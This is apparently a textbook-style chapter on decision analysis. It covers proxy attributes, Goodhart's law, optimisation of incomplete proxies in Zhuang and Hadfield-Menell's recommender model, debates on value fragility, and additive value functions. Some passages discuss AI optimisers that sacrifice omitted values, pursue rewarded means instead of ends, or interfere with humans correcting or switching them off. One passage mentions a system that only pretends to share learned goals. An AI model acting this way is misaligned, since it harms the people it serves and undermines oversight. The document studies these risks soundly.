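Somebody who uses a proxy has to make two judgements. To decide how much to spend on reducing a pollutant, for instance, they must estimate how much illness it causes and decide how much preventing illness is worth to them. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) reports a study in which the same people assessed options for controlling pollution, once with illness as the attribute and once with a proxy for it. People tended to give the proxy more weight than their answers about illness could justify. The two sets of answers would have agreed if people had treated the proxy purely as a sign of illness.

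Suppose a participant would pay $200 to prevent a day of illness and accepts that each unit of pollution causes half a day of illness. Preventing one unit should then be worth $100 to them. If they offer $150, they give the proxy one and a half times the weight it should have.

But putting a heavier weight on the proxy is a mistake only if participants care about pollution solely because it causes illness. They may also dislike haze or worry about forests, in which case the illness attribute omits some of what they care about, and their answers about pollution may be closer to what they want. The comparison also relies on a figure for how much illness pollution causes, and a participant will look biased if they doubt it. α also can't learn from an experiment on pollution policy how far it would overrate distance from the motorway.

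One remedy is to make the two judgements separately. Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006), in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, consider a person who receives a ready-made list of attributes, as α does from the broker. The person first identifies their objectives, then builds one model that predicts performance on each objective from the attributes and another that represents their preferences over the objectives. Together, the two models determine how much each attribute should count.

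In the simplest version, both models are weighted sums. If x_j is the level of attribute j and b_ij is its effect on objective i, the predicted level of objective i is Σ_j b_ij x_j. If objective i has weight k_i, attribute j gets a total weight of Σ_i k_i b_ij.

Suppose α scores houses from 0 to 1 on space and on remoteness, and thinks that

- comfort = 0.6 × space + 0.4 × remoteness
- fun = 1 − remoteness

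If comfort has a weight of 0.7 and fun 0.3, the overall value is 0.3 + 0.42 × space − 0.02 × remoteness. Remoteness has almost no net effect, because the quiet it brings is worth nearly as much to α as the evenings with friends that it prevents. If the broker had asked how important remoteness was, α might well have said "very", since it strongly affects both comfort and fun.

Butler and colleagues tested the approach by simulation. Working through the objectives led to less error than weighting the attributes directly, unless there were only a few attributes and objectives. That exception makes sense because the two-step method requires more judgements, each of which can be wrong, and a small problem has less confusion to clear up. Real decision makers may make different errors from the simulated ones. For a pollution policy, the method also lets a toxicologist supply the effects on illness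 while the public supplies the weights.

### Picking the highest score

An attribute that is good enough for comparing three houses may fail when an agent searches through thousands. Suppose α has a program that uses the listings to score every house on the market for comfort and returns the highest-scoring one. If all the houses were equally comfortable, the program would return the house it overrated most.

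In practice comfort varies too. Let true comfort have a standard deviation of 10 points, and let the score equal true comfort plus an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 10, with both following a bell curve. On average, the winner looks like this:

| Houses searched | Winner's score above the average | Winner's true comfort above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
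| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 |

In every row, half of the apparent gain is error, because error accounts for half of the variance in the scores. More generally, the genuine share of the gain is ρ², the square of the correlation between the score and true comfort. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses this model to explain Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The paper concludes that "stronger optimization does not help" and that only better proxies do, but this doesn't follow from the model. If α searches 1,000 listings instead of 100, it will be more disappointed when it moves in, but it will still have a more comfortable house.

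The conclusion changes if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. For example, one listing in a thousand might have an extra zero, so that a house of 100 m² appears as 1,000 m². If α looks at three houses, it will almost certainly not see such a misprint. If its program searches 10,000 houses for the largest, about ten will have misprints, and the program will return one of them. That house will be of ordinary size, so the search will not have helped α get a larger one.

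*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases by comparing how common extreme values are in the true goal and in the proxy's errors. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, optimising the proxy remains useful ("benign" Goodhart). As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero and further optimisation is useless ("weak"). In the worst case, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm ("strong").

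Optimising a proxy may do harm when its errors depend on the goal. If the sellers of the worst houses exaggerate the most, α may find worse and worse houses as it moves up the list. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if extreme values of both are rare. But they also construct a case in which extreme errors are common, extreme values of the goal are rare, and optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse.

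It also matters which alternatives the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a model with few enough possible outputs to calculate everything exactly. It compares two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9. Proxy A overrates poor outputs that the system rarely produces, and proxy B mainly overrates a poor output that it already produces often. Before optimisation, the true reward is 0.31.

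With proxy A, flexible optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67, but the reward then falls to 0.40 as the optimisation pressure increases. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples raises it to 0.68, after which it falls towards 0.10. With proxy B, both methods reduce the true reward from the start. The model's restricted optimiser, which can make only limited adjustments, ends at 0.60 with proxy A but falls to 0.04 with proxy B. Restricting the optimiser therefore protects against errors in the proxy that are far from what the optimiser already does, but not against errors close by. α can still get some protection by having somebody inspect the top few houses before it buys one.

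### When an attribute is missing

Misprints are errors in measuring an attribute that the agent included. Another common problem is leaving an attribute out altogether, since people miss about half of their own objectives when they list them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a powerful optimiser works from an incomplete list.

In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a human's utility U strictly increases in each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also strictly increases in every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes and increases in each of those. The robot then changes the world gradually, and its proxy score approaches the highest attainable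 value, or grows without limit if it has no upper limit.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four levels to add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

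Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the totals change as follows:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. After the second row, true utility falls with every gain in the proxy, though a designer who watched only the proxy would still see steady improvement. The trade-off is worst at the last step, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility falls by 1.86.

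The damage stops at 14.14 here because reducing diversity below zero would free no more attention (its square would start to rise again). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases where an omitted attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources. It assumes that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which means roughly that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with something impossible or something worse than u. The theorem says that optimising any incomplete proxy will then eventually push utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. The proof is short:

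1. Choose any level u and call the feasible states with at least that much utility acceptable.
2. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score of them all.
3. Starting from that state, reduce the omitted attribute slightly. This frees resources, which the robot can spend on an attribute in the proxy.
4. The new state has a higher proxy score than every acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable itself.
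5. The robot eventually achieves a proxy score that no acceptable state can match, at which point utility has fallen below u.

The robot in this proof has nothing against diversity or well-being. It reduces them because they use up resources.

### Which assumptions matter

The third step holds only if the omitted attribute competes with the others. If α requires a builder with a fixed budget to maximise floor area and omits insulation, the builder will spend less on insulation to pay for more floor area. But omitting the view does no harm if the view depends only on the plot.

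The compactness assumption requires the trade between attributes to get worse as it goes on. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is their sum, and the resource constraint is that the sum can't exceed 10. An optimiser that wastes nothing can then keep lowering one attribute and raising the other by the same amount, and utility will still be 10. The set of acceptable states is therefore unbounded, so it isn't compact and the theorem doesn't apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the trade with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, the extra utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. Roughly speaking, the theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the agent gets more of it. This seems realistic for most things people want. For example, a second bathroom is worth less to a household than the first, and a ninth is worth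 very little.

The proxy must also keep rewarding increases in its attributes without limit, which minimum requirements like those for hen cages don't do. An agent that only has to meet minimum levels has no reason to sacrifice everything else for one more square centimetre of space, although it may do so if it is also maximising profit.

The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, but not how soon utility starts to fall. In the content system, utility rose by four points before it began to fall. A weak optimiser with an incomplete list of objectives may never reach the point where utility falls, which is probably why incomplete lists have served people reasonably well.

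### Remedies, and their price

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, because the omitted attributes have not changed. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has specified. Researchers have tried to approximate this remedy by penalising large changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing so robustly will remain hard.

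The second remedy is to let the human change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough on its own. A robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the human could react, so in the worst case the best policy is never to switch it on. The remedy works if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as improving the proxy requires. The human should then put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy and revise the selection as the world changes. In the content example, those attributes are initially revenue and engagement, and they remain the right proxy until all four levels reach 5. At that point the sensitivities are equal and the human should stop the robot. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the human to keep up, and must not interfere with the human's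 ability to change the proxy.

With both remedies, the process reaches the best possible state. At each step the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while holding the rest constant.

All of this assumes that the human knows their own utility function but can't convey all of it to the robot. That assumption didn't hold for the students who left out objectives they considered important, since nobody can estimate the sensitivity of an attribute they haven't thought of. Regular checks may still help them, because people often notice that they cared about something when it starts to disappear.

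### Wrong weights and rewarded means

Including every attribute people care about in a proxy isn't enough either, because the proxy can still trade them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies that have this flaw but do increase in every attribute. For example, people may value 2a + b while the proxy is a + 2b. A state is *efficient* if no feasible state improves on it in one attribute without losing in another. The paper proves that a proxy of this kind can lead to a utility of η or lower exactly when some efficient state has utility that low.

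If every efficient state is tolerable, wrong weights alone can't cause a disaster, but they could if some efficient states are very bad. In the content example, the worst efficient states have a level of 10 for one attribute and 0 for the other three. A proxy with nearly all its weight on revenue would lead to one of these states and halve the attainable utility, from 20 to 10, but no set of positive weights could do worse.

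*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that slightly reward a means to an end. In its example, an agent receives a large reward M each time it reaches a terminal goal, then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can return. On the way, it passes through an instrumental goal. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. If a round trip takes 1,000 steps, an agent that pursues the terminal goal receives an average of M/1,000 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal gives fifty times as much, so the agent never goes further. Similarly, a house-hunting agent that got a small daily reward for having savings might never buy a house. Analysts who list means next to fundamental objectives usually worry about double counting, but a strong optimiser can also pursue the means and ignore the end.

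A designer who knew in advance what the agent would be able to do could avoid many of these errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the designer lacks this knowledge. It defines a proxy so that, given the designer's true preferences, the proxy carries no further information about the environment in which the agent will act. α's broker is in a better position because there are only three houses and α can look at all of them.

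### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a much stronger claim in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values reliably and in detail. He doesn't require the future to look human and would welcome strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, but he thinks even such a future will come about only if something values it and acts accordingly.

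Yudkowsky argues by imagining minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom may find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. A mind that values the feelings that go with discovery and friendship, but not their connection to anything real, may spend eternity feeling that it has made discoveries without making any. A mind that values everything except subjective experience may make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

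Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily see endless repetition as pointless, because the standard for judging it so exists only in human brains. He also rejects the argument that any successful mind would have boredom because boredom is useful. He accepts that a mind has to explore to find good options, but argues that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

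The omitted-attribute theorem supports part of this. Novelty takes resources, and a mind that doesn't value it will use them for something else. But it doesn't follow that losing one attribute destroys almost all value. With additive utility, the content system loses both diversity and well-being and still scores 14 out of 20. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a utility function in which the other attributes are worth little when one is missing.

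Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the future could be, makes this explicit by treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and each is at 90% of its best level, the average is 90% but the product is only 35%. To keep half of the possible value, all ten would have to be at about 93%. The factors it suggests include the number of people who ever live, the treatment of digital minds and the correct theory of well-being. The essay measures value by gambles, as a utility function does. A future has less than half the value of the best one if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be better. Forethought concedes that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. Many people would refuse that gamble if the alternative were a world of free and happy people, and they can consistently reject the product.

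Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all set some component of value to zero, so they are little guide to the effects of smaller errors. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make mistakes like forgetting boredom when they write down human values from memory, and Grace guesses that specifying values this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that machines learn from examples.

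She also points out that human values differ from one person to the next, and perhaps between two careful reflections by the same person. Letting an AI whose values fell within that range decide the future would be no worse, in expectation, than letting other people decide it. Grace thinks nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. As an exception, she allows that training might produce a system that only pretends to share the goals it learned, and whose real goals could be arbitrarily far from them.

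The content example supports Grace's distinction. If the proxy includes all four attributes but overrates two by 20% and underrates the other two by 20%, the optimum has a true utility of 19.6 out of 20. Leaving two out entirely reduces true utility by almost 30%. But an error that looks small can still reduce it greatly. Suppose an agent divides 20 units of a resource among four attributes, and true utility is the sum of their square roots. An equal split is best and gives 8.9. If the proxy instead adds up the four amounts, with one of them weighted 1% too high, the agent will put all 20 units into that one, for a true utility of 4.5, because the proxy leaves out the diminishing returns.

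The comparison with faces has a similar weakness. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image a classifier rates highest, without requiring it to resemble a photograph, they often get patterns that are meaningless to people. Searching for the highest score tends to find errors, which is why the largest house in the listings is a misprint. For the same reason, a learned model of human values could be accurate on ordinary cases and still give its highest score to something awful.

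How much this matters depends on how hard future systems will maximise. Grace doubts that they will go to extremes, since an agent can reliably promote a goal without taking every opportunity to do so. Customers also have reason to prefer such agents if full maximisers tend to cause damage. It also matters whether people can correct a proxy after they see what it does. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can revise it repeatedly, while Yudkowsky considers a future in which nobody who still holds the missing value has the power to restore it.

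## When the parts can be added up

α could not choose a house because its rankings on costs, fun and comfort disagreed. A ranking doesn't show whether the village is slightly quieter than the suburb or much quieter. Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge the resulting problem at the end of their paper. If α cares more about costs than about centrality, a suburban house that is one dollar cheaper beats a downtown one. They suggest adding "distances" between the levels of an attribute. An additive value function contains such distances, together with the rates at which α would exchange one for another.

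### Weighted sums and nested weights

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for an outcome, where xᵢ is its level of attribute i. An additive value function has the form

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Each vᵢ scores the levels of one attribute, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ are positive and sum to 1. If attribute i moves from its worst level to its best and nothing else changes, the total rises by wᵢ. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing which levels count as worst and best.

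The scores don't have to be proportional to the levels, so a curved score can make the last few litres of air worth far more than the others. Abbas argues that the additive form can't be right for wealth and air, because the money that would compensate someone for losing some air depends on how much air they have left. This objection applies only to the version he uses, which multiplies the raw levels by constants and so values every litre equally. The alternative he proposes, x·y^η, is equivalent to an additive form, since its logarithm, log x + η log y, ranks all outcomes in the same order. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to the theory behind additive value functions, goes the other way, using exponentials to turn sums into products that give the same ranking. The difference between sums and products matters only when the numbers are also used to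 rank gambles.

Additive functions can be nested in a tree. Suppose α gives costs a weight of 0.5, fun 0.3 and comfort 0.2, and within comfort gives quietness 0.4 and size 0.6. Then

- comfort = 0.4 × quietness + 0.6 × size
- total = 0.5 × costs + 0.3 × fun + 0.2 × comfort

Substituting the first line into the second gives quietness an overall weight of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and size 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In a deeper tree, an attribute's overall weight is the product of all the weights along its branch. Since the weights at each split sum to 1, the overall weights at the bottom also sum to 1.

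### Scoring the houses

α still needs scores for the levels. Suppose it scores price on a straight line from 1 at $0 to 0 at $220,000, and floor area on a straight line from 0 at 50 m² to 1 at 100 m². For centrality it gives the suburb 0, the village 0.4 and downtown 1. For quietness it gives the suburb 0.5, the village 1 and downtown 0. These numbers, like the weights, are illustrative, but they respect α's rankings.

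| House | Costs (weight 0.5) | Centrality (0.3) | Quietness (0.08) | Size (0.12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.564 |
| Village | 0.136 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.388 |
| Downtown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |

With these numbers, α should stay where it is.

α can check whether it believes the numbers by converting them into dollars. A price difference of $220,000 is worth 0.5, so 0.01 on the total is worth $4,400. One extra square metre adds 0.0024, or $1,056. The village house's advantages over the current one in neighbourhood and size add 0.256, or $112,640, but the house costs $190,000. If α would happily pay $150,000 for it, something in the table is wrong. The weight on costs is an obvious suspect. If α reduced it below about 0.37 and raised fun and comfort in proportion, the village house would come first.

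With so few houses, α could also do without a value function. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who chooses among five offices by *even swaps*. He changes an office's level on one attribute and works out what change in another would exactly compensate him. Once all the remaining offices have the same level on an attribute, he can ignore that attribute. He also drops any office that another equals or beats on every attribute, until only one is left. But if a sixth office comes on the market, he has to work out a new round of swaps, whereas with a value function he could score it immediately.

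### One attribute under two objectives

Because neighbourhood affects both fun and comfort, α's tree of objectives is finer than the broker's list of three attributes. The sum still works, because the two contributions add up to a single score for each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Through fun | Through comfort | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Village | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
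| Downtown | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The total is therefore an additive function of the three attributes, with one term each for price, neighbourhood and floor area. If centrality and quietness affected each other's value, only the numbers in the last column would change. An interaction between quietness and size would be more serious, because they depend on different attributes and separate scores for neighbourhood and floor area could not capture it.

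α's choices among houses can reveal the last column but not how it divides into fun and comfort. Another agent could reach the same three totals for different reasons and would always choose the same house. The division matters when α has to explain its choice, or when a change affects only one of the reasons, as a new motorway would.

α could instead measure centrality and quietness separately, for example by minutes to the centre and a scale of noise levels. These would be two attributes that can vary independently, at least in principle, and α would have to check that it can add them. In practice few houses are both central and silent. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, warns that the mathematics is harder when some combinations of levels are unavailable, and that the literature has underestimated the difficulties.

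### Why independence is needed

A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the others if the agent's preferences over the group don't depend on the levels at which the others are held fixed. The attributes are *mutually* preferentially independent if this is true of every group.

Any agent with an additive value function has such preferences. Consider two houses that differ in price and floor area but are both in the suburb:

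1. Each total contains the same term for the neighbourhood.
2. Subtracting that term from both totals doesn't change which is larger, so the comparison depends only on price and floor area.
3. If both houses were downtown, the term to subtract would be different, but the comparison would be the same.

If α preferred the larger, more expensive house in the suburb but the smaller, cheaper one downtown, no choice of scores and weights could represent its preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. An additive function would have to score red both above and below white.

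Before using an additive function, α has to check pairs of attributes for independence as well as single ones. α might want more space and a lower price in every neighbourhood, so that each attribute passes the check on its own. But it might pay $2,000 for an extra square metre in the village, where friends would stay the night, and only $500 downtown, where it would meet them in restaurants. Its trade-off between price and floor area then depends on the neighbourhood, so it can't use an additive function.

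### The representation theorem

Independence is also very nearly sufficient. Suppose that

- the agent can compare any two outcomes, and its preferences are transitive,
- at least three attributes matter to it,
- the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, and
- two technical conditions, solvability and the Archimedean condition, hold.

If an agent's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, some additive value function represents them. The agent doesn't have to add anything up in its head.

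Solvability means, roughly, that the agent can offset a change in one attribute by a suitable change in another. The Archimedean condition is that enough equal steps, however small, will add up to more than any given difference. Together they exclude an agent that wouldn't pay one extra cent for any amount of floor space. Duncan Luce, who surveys the theory in a chapter of Bell, Keeney and Raiffa's *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977), calls Archimedean conditions infuriating to empirical scientists because nobody can test them directly.

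The theorem also limits α's choice of numbers to the zero point of each attribute's score and one unit common to all of them. Its preferences determine the rest. The doctor who ranked five cities could square her scores without changing the ranking, but if α squared only its scores for floor area, it would change how much it would pay for a larger house.

In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), the economist Gerard Debreu proved a version of the theorem for attributes that vary continuously. Luce and the statistician John Tukey published an algebraic version for two attributes in 1964. David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky weakened its assumptions in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988), Wakker generalised Debreu's theorem but argued that the algebraic approach is preferable.

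### Two attributes

With only two attributes, independence is too weak. An agent that always wants more space and a lower price satisfies it automatically, whatever trades it would make between them. The agent's preferences must also satisfy the *Thomsen condition*. Suppose α is comparing houses that differ only in floor area and price, and is indifferent

- between 50 m² for $100,000 and 70 m² for $120,000, and
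- between 70 m² for $75,000 and 100 m² for $100,000.

For α, going from 50 to 70 m² makes up for a price rise from $100,000 to $120,000, and going from 70 to 100 m² makes up for a rise from $75,000 to $100,000. If values add up, α must then be indifferent between 50 m² for $75,000 and 100 m² for $120,000. The Thomsen condition requires this indifference. If α strictly prefers one of the two, its preferences can still be transitive and independent, but no additive function fits them.

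Debreu treated this as a problem in geometry. If the two attributes are the axes of a graph, preferences are additive when stretching and squeezing the axes can make all the indifference curves parallel straight lines. The geometer Gerhard Thomsen had already solved this for smooth curves.

A third attribute makes the extra condition unnecessary, because the agent can use it as a yardstick. Suppose the houses also differ in commuting time, and that both indifferences above are for houses with a 30-minute commute. Suppose too that, at a price of $100,000, α is indifferent between 50 m² with a 30-minute commute and 70 m² with a 45-minute one. The Thomsen condition then follows from independence:

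1. The trade between floor area and commuting doesn't depend on price. So 50 m² for $75,000 with a 30-minute commute is as good as 70 m² for $75,000 with a 45-minute one.
2. The trade between floor area and price doesn't depend on commuting. So 70 m² for $75,000 is as good as 100 m² for $100,000 when both have a 45-minute commute, as it is at 30 minutes.
3. At 70 m², paying $120,000 with a 30-minute commute is as good as paying $100,000 with a 45-minute one, because both are as good as 50 m² for $100,000 with a 30-minute commute. This trade doesn't depend on floor area, so it also holds at 100 m².

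By transitivity, 50 m² for $75,000 is as good as 100 m² for $120,000, both with a 30-minute commute.

The argument requires a commuting time that exactly offsets the extra 20 m², but α's actual third attribute is neighbourhood, which has only three levels, and possibly none of them offsets the space exactly. Standard versions of the theorem exclude discrete attributes like this, as Christophe Gonzales points out. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* contains a result that fits α's case. Independence alone is enough only if at least three attributes are solvable. If the Thomsen condition also holds, two solvable attributes are enough, and additivity extends to the rest. α should therefore check the Thomsen condition for price and floor area as well as independence.

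Solvability usually fails when every attribute has only a few levels. An analyst can then write each stated preference as an inequality between two sums of scores and have a computer search for scores that satisfy all the inequalities. Luce reports a proof by Dana Scott and Suppes that no finite list of such conditions can replace this search for sets of every size.

### Finding the scores for one attribute

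An analyst can score a continuous attribute by finding midpoints. A level is the midpoint between two others if the agent values moving from the worse one to that level as much as moving from there to the better one.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's consultant cares about his commute and the percentage of his clients who live near the office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the percentage rose from 70% to 78%. He would also accept it if the percentage rose from 78% to 88%. Both increases offset the same five minutes, so they are worth the same, and 78% is midway in value between 70% and 88%. If 70% scores 0 and 88% scores 1, then 78% scores 0.5. The analyst can divide each half in the same way to find the levels that score 0.25 and 0.75, and draw a curve through the points.

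The consultant only has to say which offices he would consider equally good, not how strongly he feels about an increase, so Machina's complaint that he wouldn't understand a question comparing two improvements doesn't apply. But the method only works if the attributes are independent, so the five minutes must be worth the same at 70% as at 78%.

α's straight line for floor area puts the midpoint at 75 m². If α said 70 m² instead, its current house would score about 0.25 for size rather than 0.2, and its total would rise from 0.564 to 0.570. The straight line for price is harder to defend. In van der Weide and colleagues' example α can borrow at most $200,000, so the last $20,000 of the downtown price should hurt much more than the first. Correcting this would only push the downtown house further behind. Neighbourhood has no levels in between, so α has to place the village directly, by asking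 how much of the improvement from suburb to downtown it would already get by moving to the village.

### Checking independence

To test whether price and floor area are independent of neighbourhood, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Tell α that all the houses are in the suburb, and ask what price for 70 m² would be exactly as good as 60 m² for $100,000.
2. Ask the same question about houses that are all downtown, without reminding α of its first answer.
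3. Repeat with other sizes, prices and neighbourhoods.
4. Do the same for the other pairs of attributes.

People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, so a small difference doesn't prove much. If the difference is large, the tester should ask for the reason. α might say that it needs a spare room only in the village, which suggests that the objectives should have included having friends to stay. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame nearly all failures of independence on badly structured attributes, though they themselves consider it easy to find cases where the condition is inadequate.

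With ten attributes, there are 1,022 groups to test for independence from the remaining attributes. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman proved that, under mild conditions, if two overlapping groups are each independent of the rest, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts they don't share. It is therefore enough to choose one attribute and test the nine pairs that contain it. Keeney uses the same set of pairs in his theorem on utility functions.

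Psychologists have also tested whether people's judgements are additive. According to Luce, Tversky found that an additive model (after taking logarithms) fitted prisoners' choices between gambles for cigarettes and candy. But Luce concedes that Norman Anderson and his colleagues had collected far more data than all the measurement theorists together, and that these data did not support additivity. Analysts therefore have reason to test whether a client's preferences are additive rather than assume it. A client who sees that an answer violates independence may want to correct it, or may have a good reason for it.

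### The objectives of an engineering firm

*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how executives at Woodward-Clyde Consultants built a value tree and then checked whether they could add up its parts. The company owned several firms that advised on projects such as earth dams and nuclear power plants. In 1972 its chairman appointed a committee to produce a long-range plan with quantified objectives. The committee started from the company's stated purpose, which was to let employees achieve their personal, professional and financial goals. It split this purpose into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, each with a weight of 0.5, and then split these into twelve attributes.

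| Branch, with its weight at that split | Attribute in 1972 | Overall weight | Change by 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial growth (0.5)* | | | |
| Shareholders' investment (0.4) | Ability to attract investment | 0.08 | Dropped |
| | Retained earnings | 0.12 | |
| Retirement plan (0.3) | Contributions to the plan | 0.045 | Merged into "growth in retirement plan" |
| | Return on the plan's investments | 0.105 | Merged into "growth in retirement plan" |
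| Compensation (0.3) | Base pay | 0.09 | |
| | Incentive pay | 0.06 | |
| *Professional capabilities (0.5)* | | | |
| Scope (0.5) | Coverage of the United States | 0.075 | |
| | Coverage abroad | 0.025 | New measure |
| | Services offered | 0.15 | |
| Proficiency (0.5) | Relevant experience | 0.125 | New measure |
| | Formal training | 0.075 | |
| | Professional development | 0.05 | Narrower definition |

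Retained earnings, for example, had a weight of 0.6 within shareholders' investment, so their overall weight was 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The 1972 committee added up the scores without testing for independence. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, later tested for it, starting with Nair's own preferences. They considered splitting base pay into separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. This would have violated independence. Nair always welcomed more pay for the candidates, but for the sake of fairness he would give up more retained earnings to bring it up to a comparable level if the other two groups got large rises than if they got little. So Keeney and Nair kept a single attribute for base pay and relied on the committee members to consider fairness when they judged it.

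Base pay and incentive pay also overlapped, since both reward people for their work. Independence didn't hold exactly, but after much checking Keeney and Nair accepted it as a reasonable approximation. The tests also showed that the ability to attract investment was redundant, because retained earnings and the two kinds of pay already covered it. Removing that attribute and merging the two retirement attributes left ten. Nair judged every pair of these to be independent of the other eight, and the rest of the committee provisionally agreed, so an additive value function existed.

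One of the ten curves rose to a peak and then fell. The company measured formal training by degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. In 1972 the committee had set the ideal at 2.25. Keeney and Nair worked out that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate to reach that average. They lowered the ideal to 2.1, where the curve peaked.

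The company also wanted to compare policies with uncertain results, so Keeney and Nair then built a utility function. It was multiplicative, but its logarithm is a sum, so an additive function would rank certain outcomes in the same order. The other committee members went through the same process, and after minor changes they agreed on a common function. They used it mainly to discuss the company's goals and find out where they disagreed. One of them said that he had made such trade-offs all his life, but that the process had "always been somewhat fuzzy". In late 1974, when the company merged its subsidiaries into a single firm, many directors judged the plan informally by whether it would improve performance on the listed attributes, without calculating a score.

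## Parts that interact

α has so far known exactly what each house is like. Suppose the broker now offers a house in another village where two things are still undecided. The council may build a road past it, which would make it noisy, and it may or may not permit an extension, without which the house is small. α now faces a gamble, so it needs a utility function. Even an agent that can add up scores for sure outcomes may be unable to add up utilities, because it may care how the risks combine.

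### The same odds in different combinations

The council's two decisions may be linked. A council that likes development will build the road and permit the extension, and one that dislikes it will do neither, so α will get either space or quiet, but not both. Or the road may have to cross the only ground where the extension could stand, in which case α will get both or neither. Suppose that in each case the two outcomes are equally likely.

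| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | quiet and large | noisy and small |
| One or the other | quiet and small | noisy and large |

Each gamble gives α a 50% chance of quiet and a 50% chance of space. Attributes are *additively independent* if the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that, like these, give the same probabilities to the levels of each attribute considered separately. In his chapter of the collection by Bell and colleagues, Peter Fishburn calls this condition "value independence" and states that a utility function is additive exactly when it holds. To check the condition, an analyst only has to test fifty-fifty gambles of this kind.

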